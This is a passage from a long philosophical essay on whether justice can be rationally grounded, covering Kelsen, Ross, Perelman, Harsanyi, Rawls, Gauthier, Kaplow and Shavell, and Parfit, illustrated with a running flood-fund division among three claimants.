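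Kelsen concludes that absolute justice is an irrational ideal, or an illusion. Through reason, people can know only human interests and the conflicts between them. A society can resolve a conflict by satisfying one interest at the expense of the other, or by a compromise, but nobody can prove that only one of these solutions is just. People can still know relative justice. The same law may be just if freedom ranks above security, and unjust if security ranks above freedom.

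Kelsen is right that the formulas are incomplete, but he goes too far when he says they can justify any social order. In the flood fund, a rule of sharing by need does not settle every detail, such as whether a second bedroom counts as a need. But on any ordinary understanding of the word, it rules out giving all the money to Ana, who has large savings. An authority that declared that Ana needs all of it would be misusing the word "need". Kelsen's survey of failures also shows only that these formulas do not supply a complete ranking, which leaves open whether a better argument could.

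### From relativism to tolerance

Kelsen ends by describing what he calls his own justice, which is one of freedom, peace, democracy and tolerance. Camacho-Castro reports that Kelsen wants an order in which nobody uses force to suppress opinions, so that people can live in peace and a scientist like himself can do his work. According to *Kelsen's Metaethics* (2022), he defended democracy and tolerance because he was a relativist about values.

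Kelsen's reading of Plato explains why he connected the denial of absolute values with democracy. *Kelsen's Criticism of Platonic Justice* (Adair-Toteff, 2022) discusses a 1933 essay in the journal *Kant-Studien* in which Kelsen argued that the *Republic* is more a bid for power than a theory of justice. Plato held that true philosophers can know the Good and should therefore rule. But other people cannot check this knowledge, so they cannot contest the right to rule that supposedly comes with it. Kelsen believed that someone who denies absolute values cannot claim power on this basis, and has reason to let majorities decide and minorities speak.

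Benito Mussolini drew the opposite lesson from relativism in a 1921 newspaper article. He argued that if all ideologies are equally fictions, everyone may create his own and impose it with all the energy he has. Neither his inference nor Kelsen's is valid. Relativism is a claim about the standing of value judgements, whereas "tolerate other people's values" is itself a value judgement, so Kelsen cannot derive it from relativism without crossing his own gap between "is" and "ought". There is no reliable historical connection between relativism and democracy either. Hobbes treated "good" and "evil" as names for each person's appetites and still wanted an absolute sovereign, while the British philosopher T. H. Green believed in an objective good and supported democracy.

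Kelsen can avoid the contradiction by saying that he merely prefers tolerance, and the words "my justice" suggest this reply. But he must then accept that reason supports his preference no more than Mussolini's. Relativism does remove one excuse for persecution, since nobody can claim to be enforcing a justice that he knows absolutely. But it gives someone who persecutes because he likes uniformity no reason to stop. Someone who believes in an objective standard has a reason for tolerance that Kelsen lacks, because she may be wrong about the standard and her opponent may have noticed something she missed.

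### Ross and the table

Ross had studied with Kelsen and was harsher about the language of justice. In *On Law and Justice* (1953 in Danish, 1958 in English) he writes that to invoke justice is "the same thing as banging on the table", because the speaker turns a demand into an absolute and gives his opponent nothing to argue for or against. Ross says that a man who opposes a rule "because it is unjust" should instead say that the rule is unjust because he opposes it.

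Ross allows one factual use of the word "just". A decision under a rule is just if the official applied the rule correctly, and unjust if he acted arbitrarily. If the trustees of the flood fund have decided to pay in proportion to loss and then underpay Ben, an auditor can show that the payment is unjust in this sense whether or not she likes the rule. Ross denies that anyone can show the rule itself to be just or unjust. People can still argue about the rule's effects, and may change their attitude to it when they learn more about them, but they are then discussing facts rather than whether the rule is just.

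The comparison with banging on the table does not fit how people use the word. One can say, "If this division is unjust, the trustees should repeat it", without condemning the division, but nobody can put a bang on the table into an if-clause. The philosopher Peter Geach made this sort of point against theories that treat moral language as an expression of attitude. Later defenders of such theories have worked out replies, though these require much more elaborate theories than Ross offers. Kelsen did not go as far as Ross. Camacho-Castro notes that Kelsen thought statements about what ought to be could have a meaning, and that he criticised Ludwig Wittgenstein for denying it, which Camacho-Castro considers a misreading of Wittgenstein.

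Ross's concession to consistency also weakens his position. If Ana says that the division is unjust because she lost more than Ben, her opponent can ask whether she would accept a smaller share than somebody who lost more than she did. If she would not, her complaint is inconsistent, and he can argue against it on that ground.

### Perelman's formal justice

The Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman gives the fullest account of this requirement of consistency in *The Idea of Justice and the Problem of Argument* (1963), whose essay on justice first appeared in French in 1945. Perelman observes that both sides in a war will agree on the need for a just peace, and that each will say it can come only when the enemy has been annihilated. Both may be sincere, because each means something different by justice. He lists six common formulas for justice, none of which anyone can apply without making further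 choices.

| Formula | Where people use it | What they still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| To each the same thing | Death, in popular imagery | Who counts as "each" |
| To each according to merit | Reward and punishment after death | Whether merit lies in results, intentions or sacrifice |
| To each according to works | Wages and examinations | How to compare work of different kinds |
| To each according to needs | Minimum wages and sickness insurance | Which needs are essential |
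| To each according to rank | Separate rules for officers and private soldiers | Which ranks to recognise |
| To each according to legal entitlement | Judges applying the law in force | Which code of law to apply |

Even the most egalitarian formula is compatible with great inequality. Perelman says the Spartan aristocrats treated one another as equals and never thought of extending this to the rest of the population.

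What the formulas share is formal justice, the principle that people in the same essential category should get the same treatment. An essential category consists of those who have the characteristic that counts, and have it to the same degree. If C is that characteristic and T is the treatment, the principle requires that for any two people *a* and *b*:

if C(*a*) = C(*b*), then T(*a*) = T(*b*)

Treatment must therefore be a function of the chosen characteristic, but the principle does not determine which characteristic or which function. Suppose that only losses count in the flood fund. No two of the three claimants lost the same amount, so every division satisfies the condition. The trustees could even pay 2,000 to Ana, 4,000 to Ben and 6,000 to Cleo, giving the least to the person who lost the most. Formal justice would constrain the trustees only if a fourth claimant had lost the same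 amount as one of these three. It does not require proportion, which is the stronger condition that T = *k* × C, where *k* is one half in the original fund.

Kelsen thought even less of the idea. He said that equality before the law means only that officials should make no distinctions the law itself does not make, which is legality and has hardly anything to do with equality. Formal justice also does not oblige a judge to follow earlier decisions. *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent* (Lyons, 1985) examines the argument that treating like cases alike requires courts to give weight to every precedent, however regrettable. Lyons finds that the principle does not support the practice if it is merely formal, and that the argument still fails if the principle is read as a demand for moral consistency. An arbitrator who thinks last year's equal division was a mistake can divide according to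 need this year and apply that rule to everyone from now on. She may have other reasons to follow precedent, such as the claimants' expectations, but these go beyond formal justice.

Perelman's conclusions in the 1945 essay are close to Ross's. He holds that a judge who has the wrong facts is unjust involuntarily, and that a judge is unjust voluntarily only if he breaks formal justice. Complaining that a judge used the wrong formula makes sense in law, which binds him to a particular one, but never in ethics. On this view, none of the flood arbitrators would be unjust for her choice of criterion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in his introduction to the English edition, quotes Perelman's view at that time that the choice of an essential characteristic is "utterly arbitrary". The exception is a dispute where both sides share wider principles that logically require one of the formulas.

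Perelman later changed his mind. Hart attributes this mainly to Perelman's study of how people actually argue, which led to a two-volume treatise with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in 1958. Lawyers and politicians seldom prove their conclusions, but they distinguish strong arguments from weak ones and start from precedents and principles that the other side already accepts. Reserving the word "reasoning" for logical demonstration, induction and the grasp of self-evident truths began to seem dogmatic. On this later view, the arbitrators could reason about proportion and need even though neither side could prove its case.

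It is hard to say what makes an argument strong. Persuading an actual audience cannot be the test, since bad arguments persuade people every day. Perelman appealed to a universal audience of all reasonable people. But each arbitrator can imagine such an audience agreeing with her, and a rule for deciding who counts as reasonable may presuppose some of the values in dispute.

### What follows from the lack of proof

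Even if Kelsen is right that nobody can prove a ranking of values, it is not irrational to have one. A woman who ranks need above proportion, gets her facts right and makes payments that follow her ranking has not gone against any evidence or contradicted herself. Sendín Mateos takes "irrational ideal" to mean an ideal whose content humans cannot know, which is a much milder charge than "contrary to reason" and fits Kelsen's argument better. The argument does count against anyone who claims without grounds to know what absolute justice requires, but a person can care about justice without claiming to know this.

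Whether the ranking is then non-rational depends partly on which of several positions Kelsen held. According to Sendín Mateos, he maintained that human beings could not know absolute values even if they existed. On that view, one of the arbitrators might be right, but nobody could tell. If justice is only relative, each may be right by her own norm. If a verdict only expresses a feeling, as Ross thought, none of them is right or wrong. On all three views, no arbitrator can prove her verdict right. Sendín Mateos reports that the Argentine philosopher Carlos Nino put Kelsen nearer to the theories on which moral judgements do not describe facts.

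The step from "nobody can prove a claim about justice" to "reason cannot assess it" requires the assumption that reason can assess only what logic or experience can establish. Kelsen assumes this in his theory of knowledge, but neither logic nor experience establishes it. He could adopt it as a rule of scientific method, and it is a sensible rule for a science of law, but people outside that science would not have to accept it.

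Perelman's comparison with induction raises the same problem for Kelsen. A scientist who expects the next sample of copper to conduct electricity is treating like cases alike, just as a fair judge does. Hume showed that we cannot prove without circularity that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, yet few people call the scientist's expectation irrational or say that reason has no bearing on it. If induction can be rationally assessed despite this lack of proof, then lack of proof is not enough to put values beyond rational assessment. A defender of Kelsen can reply that the scientist will have to revise something if the next sample fails to conduct, whereas an arbitrator who divides by need can see every consequence of her decision without being forced to prefer proportion. This is a stronger ground than the lack of proof for doubting that we can choose between the criteria by reason,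 but it assumes that a consequence she finds unacceptable on reflection is not evidence against her criterion.

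## Rationality as consistency, and attempts to derive justice from it

While Kelsen and Ross were denying that reason could rank values, a few mathematicians and economists were developing a definition of rationality that didn't require it to. On their definition, a person is rational if her preferences are consistent with one another, whatever she prefers. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern turned it into axioms in the 1940s, and the statistician Leonard Savage published a fuller version in 1954. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier all tried to derive a theory of justice from this definition, though it seems poorly suited to the purpose.

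### Consistent preferences

Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe things by the bets they would accept. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives a simple case. Someone chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if he loses. If she bets on his winning, she is acting as if his chance is at least one half, even if she has never thought of a figure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that people know the chances, and used them to measure how much people want things. Savage showed how to work out both the probabilities and the strength of the desires from a person's preferences, if they meet certain conditions.

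*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four standard conditions that apply to prospects, meaning possible outcomes together with the chance of each.

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, she ranks tea at least as high as water.
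- **Independence:** if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a 50 per cent chance of tea (otherwise water) to a 50 per cent chance of coffee (otherwise water).
- **Continuity:** if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, then some gamble between tea and water is better than coffee for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse.

If her preferences meet these conditions, one can give every outcome a utility so that she always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility, calculated as in the penicillin case by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. The brother in that case used utilities to work out what to do, whereas here they only record preferences the agent already has. Let tea have utility 1 and water 0. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and an 80 per cent chance of tea with a 20 per cent chance of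 water, coffee has utility 0.8. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so one cannot tell from these numbers whether she wants tea more than somebody else does.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an arbitrator of the flood fund prefers need to proportion, equality to need, and proportion to equality. The fund is about to pay in proportion to loss, and an administrator offers to change the rule for a fee of 100 each time, taken from the fund. The arbitrator thinks each change is well worth the fee, so she pays to move from proportion to need, then to equality, then back to proportion. She ends with the rule she started with, but the fund has shrunk from 12,000 to 11,700. Ana gets 5,850 instead of 6,000, Ben 3,900 instead of 4,000, and Cleo 1,950 instead of 2,000. Forty such rounds would use up the whole fund.

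Someone who foresees the third offer can refuse the first, so this simple pump works only on people who don't plan ahead. Philosophers have designed more complicated pumps for people who do, and have argued about those too. But the cycle is a problem even if no administrator exploits it, because the arbitrator thinks another division is better whichever of the three she chooses. The case for completeness is much weaker, because an arbitrator who cannot decide whether need matters more than proportion has not contradicted herself.

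None of the four conditions restricts what the preferences are about. Suppose three people each choose between ways of paying themselves and a stranger. The first cares only about her own money. The second cares only about equality, so her utility is minus the gap between the two amounts. The third wants the stranger to have as little as possible, so her utility is minus the stranger's amount.

| Chooser's money, stranger's money | Selfish utility | Egalitarian utility | Malicious utility |
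|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60 | 70 | −10 | −60 |
| 50, 50 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 40, 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |

The selfish person picks 70 and 60, the egalitarian picks 50 and 50, and the malicious one gives up 30 of her own money to leave the stranger with nothing. If each also ranks gambles by her expected utility, all three satisfy all four conditions. So economists can write a taste for fairness into a utility function as easily as any other taste, and consistency alone cannot make justice rational. To derive justice from rational choice, one has to add an assumption about the situation in which people choose.

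### Harsanyi's equal chances

Harsanyi added the condition that the person choosing does not know who they are. Mongin and Pivato (2016) credit two of his papers, from 1953 and 1955, with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. By then, critics had weakened support for the old idea that social welfare is simply the sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi recalls at the start of the 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that the economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function of any form, which each person could choose to suit their own ethical or political values. Harsanyi thought rationality left people much less freedom in choosing that function.

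One of his arguments concerns a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he would be a wealthy capitalist under one and a minor official under the other. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference and not a moral judgement. To make a moral judgement, the man must choose as if he had the same chance of being anyone in either society. With *n* people, that chance is 1/*n*. If he maximises expected utility, he ranks societies by

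V = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is their average utility. He also has to imagine having each person's tastes. In Harsanyi's example, whether it is fair to feed students in a dormitory mostly on fish depends on whether they like fish, not on whether the judge does.

This requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and the axioms give no way to do that. Harsanyi answers that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so anyone with Ana's inherited traits and life history would have her utility function. He admits that our comparisons are often wrong, but points out that we make them whenever we decide which friend needs our time more.

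The moral value comes from the equal chances. The capitalist knows who he is, and he can refuse to pretend otherwise without violating any of the four conditions. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's 1955 claim that a rational person's impersonal preferences must follow the average "without any additional ethical postulates". But "impersonal" already contains such a postulate. Harsanyi came close to saying so in 1975, when he noted that one can read the equal chances as the "purely moral principle" of giving everybody's interests the same weight.

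His other main argument, the aggregation theorem, does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms.
2. The social ranking, which says which prospects are better overall, satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking treats them as equally good.

The last assumption is a weak form of the Pareto principle, which says more generally that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

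W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why it has to be a sum by dividing fruit between two people, and the same reasoning works with grants for Ana and Ben. Under a joint plan, a coin toss decides whether both get a grant or neither does. Under a split plan, Ana gets a grant on heads and Ben gets one on tails. Each has a 50 per cent chance under either plan, so each is indifferent, and assumption 3 makes the plans equally good. By assumption 2, the value of a plan is its expected utility, so

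½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Ana) + ½W(only Ben)

If W(neither) is 0, then W(both) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben), so the value of helping both is the sum of the values of helping each alone.

An egalitarian should object to assumption 3. The split plan always leaves one person with a grant and the other without, while the joint plan always leaves them equal. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes therefore has a reason to prefer the joint plan even though Ana and Ben are indifferent, and assumption 3 excludes that reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe their own, stronger version of the assumption as an expression of ethical individualism. That view is plausible, but an egalitarian can reject it without contradicting herself.

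Assumption 2 excludes another common view about fairness. Suppose there is only one grant, and Ana and Ben have equal claims to it. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin may be better than giving the grant to one of them outright. But if giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben are equally good, the expected utility axioms imply that the coin toss is exactly as good as either. Harsanyi replied that birth was a lottery that had already given everyone an equal chance. This is a weak answer for a trustee who can still give Ana and Ben an equal chance by tossing a coin.

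The theorem does not fix the weights either, so a society could count Ana's utility ten times as heavily as Ben's. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Amartya Sen objected that even an equally weighted sum need not be utilitarian, because utilities that record preferences among gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is 4.47, but if one has 10 and the other 0, it is 3.16. The equal outcome has the higher total utility, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point. They conclude that the theorem links the right attitude towards inequality with the right attitude towards risk. If a gamble with an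 even chance of doubling or destroying a person's well-being is as good for him as keeping what he has, then society should maximise total well-being. If the gamble is worse for him, society should give extra weight to people who are badly off.

### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used ignorance differently. He imagines people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, their talents and their idea of a good life. They want as much as they can get of rights, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever their aims turn out to be. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the worst-off group, a condition he calls the difference principle. In *Justice,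 Fairness and Rationality*, a review of the book, Feinberg quotes Rawls's description of moral philosophy as "part of the theory of rational choice".

The argument for the difference principle draws on maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that compares options by their worst possible outcomes. Suppose two societies each have three groups of equal size.

| | Best-off | Middle | Worst-off | Average |
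|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 53.3 |
| Society B | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 |

Harsanyi's chooser compares the averages and picks A, while a chooser who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, 10 and 40, and picks B. Neither knows who he will be, so their ignorance does not explain why they choose differently.

Part of the explanation is whether the numbers measure utility or income. If they are utilities, they already include any dislike of risk, and Harsanyi's chooser must pick A. If they are incomes, he first has to convert them into utilities. If utility is the square root of income, A still wins narrowly, with an average utility of 6.80 to B's 6.70. If utility is the logarithm of income, B wins because the product of its incomes is larger, at 90,000 against A's 54,000. So a sufficiently cautious chooser can pick B while maximising expected utility.

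The other part is the probabilities. Suppose again that the figures are utilities, and let *p* be the chance of being in the worst-off group, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two. A is then worth 75 − 65*p* and B is worth 47.5 − 7.5*p*, so B is better once *p* exceeds about 48 per cent. Harsanyi objects that using maximin amounts to assigning a probability of one, or nearly one, to the worst possibility. Preferring B in this case requires a much lower probability than that, though still a higher one than the one in three that equal chances would give.

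Rawls denied that people in the original position have any basis for assigning probabilities. He thought maximin suited a choice in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum he can secure, and faces other options with outcomes he could not accept. He also thought that people would find it easier to justify a cautious choice to their descendants. Harsanyi replied that a descendant could reasonably complain if an ancestor had voted for an absolute priority for the worst off that now denied the descendant a life-saving drug.

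Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin concerns a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. This breaks the continuity condition, under which a small enough risk of death must be worth taking. In another case, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the doctor should treat the patient with cancer, because he is the worse off.

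The flight example shows that maximin is a bad general rule for living. It does not refute Rawls, because he recommended the rule only under special conditions, and a traveller with good evidence about the safety of planes does not meet them. The doctor's choice is also a poor test, since Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's basic institutions, but it shows how much the principle depends on that restriction. Giving the worst off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses, is hard to accept for institutions too.

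In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls said that maximin as a criterion of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and he offered reasons for the former that did not depend on the latter. This protects the difference principle from the story about the flight, but it also gives up much of what made the argument look like rational choice. *Minimizing maximin* (Hubin, 1980) concludes that Rawls had not shown maximin to be the only rational way to choose in the original position. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than to a technical mistake by either side. This seems right, because before anyone behind the veil can calculate, somebody outside it has to decide what the veil hides and whether to supply probabilities. Rawls defended his own description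 partly by a moral test, which was how well the resulting principles fit our considered judgements in reflective equilibrium.

### Gauthier's bargain

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) drops the veil of ignorance. Its bargainers know who they are and take no interest in one another's welfare. They agree to moral constraints because cooperation produces more than each could get alone, and they bargain over how to share the extra.

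To settle the bargain, each person begins by claiming the most he could get from cooperation without driving the others away. The claims usually add up to more than there is, so people have to concede. Gauthier measures each person's relative concession as

(claim − final share) / (claim − baseline)

where the baseline is what the person would have without an agreement. A concession of 0 means that he gets everything he claimed, and a concession of 1 means that he gains nothing by cooperating. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, picks the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. He argues that it is rational to accept this because every other outcome asks somebody to concede more than anyone has to concede here.

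Suppose Ana would earn 20 alone and Ben 10, and together they can earn 90. Ana can claim up to 80, which leaves Ben his 10, and Ben can claim up to 70. If utility is proportional to money, the rule gives Ana 50 and Ben 40, so each concedes half of the gain they could have claimed. Now suppose Ana could take Ben's tools, so that without an agreement she would have 30 and he would have nothing. The same rule then gives her 60 and him 30. Gauthier excludes this baseline with a condition, adapted from John Locke, that forbids people to improve their own position by worsening someone else's. The condition is attractive, but Ana could do better without it. Gauthier argues that nobody would willingly keep a bargain that began with robbery, but this gives Ana a reason to accept the condition only if Ben is able to resist or withdraw.

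The choice of claims matters as much as the choice of baseline. Gauthier designed his rule for goods that people produce together, which the flood fund is not, but the fund is a good test of how much the rule determines. If the claimants get nothing unless they agree, every baseline is 0.

| Most that each may claim | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fund | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2/3 |
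| Their own loss | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1/2 |
| Loss their savings cannot cover | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The last row treats Ben's few savings as negligible, and Ana has no claim to concede. The shares match those chosen by the arbitrators who favoured equality, proportion and need, so each could reach her original answer with the same bargaining rule by choosing the right limit on claims.

Gauthier still had to explain why anyone should keep the bargain when cheating pays, which is the Foole's old question. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever he expects to gain by it. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, and with nobody else. Suppose each party gets 3 if both keep an agreement and 1 if both break it or make none. Someone who breaks it alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Let *r* be the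 proportion of constrained maximisers, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. The expected results are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3*rq*

If half the population is constrained, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximiser expects 1.7 and the straightforward one 1.3. If *q* rises to 0.6, the figures are 1.5 and 1.9, so the straightforward maximiser does better. Hobbes had warned that others would find out about a breach, whereas Gauthier warns that they will recognise a cheat's character beforehand and never give him the chance to break an agreement.

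This reply is better than Hobbes's because it covers even a breach that nobody could discover afterwards. But it fails for someone who can fake trustworthiness well enough. Many critics also deny that when a disposition is rational to have, every act it leads to is rational. A shopkeeper might benefit from being the sort of person who would ruin himself to punish a thief, since thieves would then avoid his shop. If a thief comes anyway, ruining himself is still a bad idea. Similarly, the man who holds his dead friend's money may have gained all his life from being trustworthy, and could still gain by keeping the money now.

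Gauthier's morality is also hard to reconcile with the view that justice is what people are due. People who can contribute nothing to the common product have nothing to bargain with, so his morality protects them only if someone who can bargain cares about them.

### The reasonable and the rational

Rawls gave up the claim that justice belongs to the theory of rational choice. In a footnote to a 1985 article, he called the claim a very misleading error. He explained that he should have said his theory uses an account of rational choice subject to reasonable conditions.

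For Rawls, rational people pursue their own good intelligently, while reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. A mine owner who offers starvation wages because he knows the miners cannot afford to leave may be entirely rational, but he is not reasonable. Rawls puts the reasonable first. The people in the original position choose rationally, but the veil stops them from using any advantage they happen to have, and Rawls imposes the veil because he thinks it models fair conditions for an agreement between free and equal citizens. He also denied that he intended to derive the content of justice from rationality alone.

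Gauthier, in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, welcomes the footnote. He says Rawls had never shown that principles of justice are principles of rational choice, so Gauthier could call his own attempt to do so a new venture. He adds that Hobbes would no doubt have made the attempt if the theory of rational choice had been available to him.

Rawls's distinction lets us call the mine owner unreasonable without calling him inconsistent. It shows that injustice is contrary to reason only if being reasonable is part of having reason, and not just a virtue with a similar name. Hume's knave could agree that he is unreasonable in Rawls's sense and ask why he should mind. By 1985 Rawls was working from ideas that he took to be implicit in the public culture of a democracy, and he was writing for people who already wanted to live together on fair terms, not trying to convert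 the knave. The three flood arbitrators are also reasonable in Rawls's sense, and they still disagree.

### Fairness and the Pareto principle

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used consistency to argue against giving weight to fairness. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, define fairness as any principle that counts in a decision independently of how well off people are, such as corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to compensate their victims. They exclude principles about how well-being itself should be distributed, so their argument does not apply to someone who only wants people to end up equally well off, but it may apply to an arbitrator who cares whether Ana's money comes to her *as compensation for her loss*.

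One of Kaplow and Shavell's arguments assumes that everyone is in the same position, for example that every motorist is equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one. Suppose a rule of corrective justice gives each motorist an expected well-being of 95, while compulsory insurance gives each 97. A lawmaker who chooses corrective justice because it is fairer makes every motorist worse off by 2. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the veil of ignorance and the golden rule also ask us to judge principles as if we were all in the same position.

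Their more general argument allows people to be in different positions. Suppose a driver has injured a cyclist. Under a regime called Fair, the driver compensates the cyclist. Under Unfair, he pays a fine of the same amount and public insurance compensates her, so both are as well off as under Fair. Unfair-II is the same as Unfair but has slightly lower administrative costs, and everyone shares the saving. Suppose the lawmaker adds up everyone's well-being and gives a bonus of 5 for corrective justice.

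| Regime | Driver | Cyclist | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60 | 80 | 5 | 145 |
| Unfair | 60 | 80 | 0 | 140 |
| Unfair-II | 60.01 | 80.01 | 0 | 140.02 |

The lawmaker chooses Fair, although both people would be better off under Unfair-II. A smaller bonus would not prevent this, because the saving could be smaller still. Any feelings the driver and the cyclist have about fair treatment are already part of their well-being. Kaplow and Shavell accept that people have such feelings and that fairness can be a useful guide to what benefits people, but they deny that fairness should count for anything more.

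According to Kaplow and Shavell, the legal scholar Howard Chang replied that their proof is valid but its assumptions can be rejected. He suggests that some notions of fairness could be modified to avoid the conflict. For instance, the lawmaker might ignore the bonus whenever everyone would gain by giving it up, and so choose Unfair-II over Fair. Kaplow and Shavell answer that a billionth of a cent per person could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the decision changes for the reason that everyone gains, including the victim whom corrective justice was supposed to protect.

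Worse, the modification can make the lawmaker's preferences cyclic, like those of the arbitrator who paid to go from proportion back to proportion. Under another regime without corrective justice, the driver might have 62 and the cyclist 79. The total is 141, so the lawmaker prefers this regime to Unfair-II. She prefers Unfair-II to Fair because both people gain. But she prefers Fair to the new regime, by 145 to 141, because the cyclist would lose and the bonus therefore counts. Chang could avoid a fixed cycle by letting the choice between two regimes depend on which others are available. Kaplow and Shavell call that position absurd, and it would at least be awkward, because a lawmaker would need a list of every feasible regime before she could compare two of them.

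A defender of fairness does better to keep the bonus and accept the conflict. If the lawmaker always ranks regimes by the totals in the table, her preferences contain no cycle and can satisfy all four conditions of expected utility theory. She rejects the Pareto principle, which is a value judgement and not a rule of consistency. Kaplow and Shavell grant that "logic alone cannot demonstrate a normative conclusion", but they can still ask her for whose sake she insists on corrective justice when even the cyclist would be better off without it. She might answer that the driver owes the cyclist compensation whether or not it is best for either of them, and that making him pay it is worth the loss of a penny each.

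## Whether final values can be irrational: the debate since 1957

A lawmaker can have consistent preferences and still keep a rule of corrective justice that leaves even the victim poorer. If she is irrational, it must be because of what she values. Instrumentalists deny that anyone can be irrational for that reason. Since 1957 some of their opponents have tried to refute them by describing an end that no rational person could have. Others have asked why anyone should take the means to an end if there is no reason to pursue the end itself.

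### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what he wants it for, he answers that he just wants it. People may suggest that the mud is a symbol, or delightful in some way, or simply something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, Anscombe thinks, they can no longer understand him as wanting it. In her view, a person who wants something must see some good in it, just as a person who believes something must take it to be true, though he can be mistaken in either case.

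Warren Quinn later described a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he passes, but not because he wants to hear anything. Quinn argued that this urge gives the man no reason to do so. If Quinn is right, merely having a desire does not give someone a reason to act on it, and instrumentalists have to explain what else an aim needs to provide one.

Whatever Anscombe's test requires, wicked aims can usually meet it. Anscombe discussed a Nazi who is about to die and spends his last hour killing Jews because he thinks this befits a Nazi, and Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who makes evil his good and could say that this keeps his will free. Both aims are appalling, but we can understand them. An arbitrator of the flood fund who wanted Cleo to get nothing, and would enjoy her disappointment, would pass the test as easily as one who wanted to relieve hardship.

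Some creatures probably also have ends without seeing any good in them. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) thinks that a person who has an end believes it is worth having, at least other things being equal. But he accepts that many animals pursue ends without being able to adopt them for reasons. He thinks humans differ because we can deliberate about even our most basic needs. An instrumentalist could accept this and say that our deliberation still starts from wants we didn't acquire by reasoning.

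### Pain on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is an end that we can understand but that still seems irrational. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will come on a Tuesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone. He would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as it would on any other day. His preferences on Monday can satisfy all the conditions of expected utility theory, so inconsistency does not explain what is wrong with him.

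Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, explains the example's importance by contrasting two kinds of theory. Desire-based theories hold that all our reasons for acting come from our desires or aims. Value-based theories hold that these reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, and that the same facts give us reasons to have some desires and not others. The two kinds of theory usually support the same actions, because most people want things that are worth having. But on Monday the man has no desire that avoiding Tuesday's agony would satisfy, so a theory based on his present desires implies that he has no reason to avoid it.

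A desire-based theory could give him a reason on Monday by counting the desires he will have on Tuesday, when he will badly want the pain to stop. In *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, Shemmer (2020) considers Parfit only partly right about what such theories imply for future reasons. Counting future desires does not help with a man who would remain indifferent on the Tuesday itself, and the philosopher Sharon Street has argued that such a man might not be irrational.

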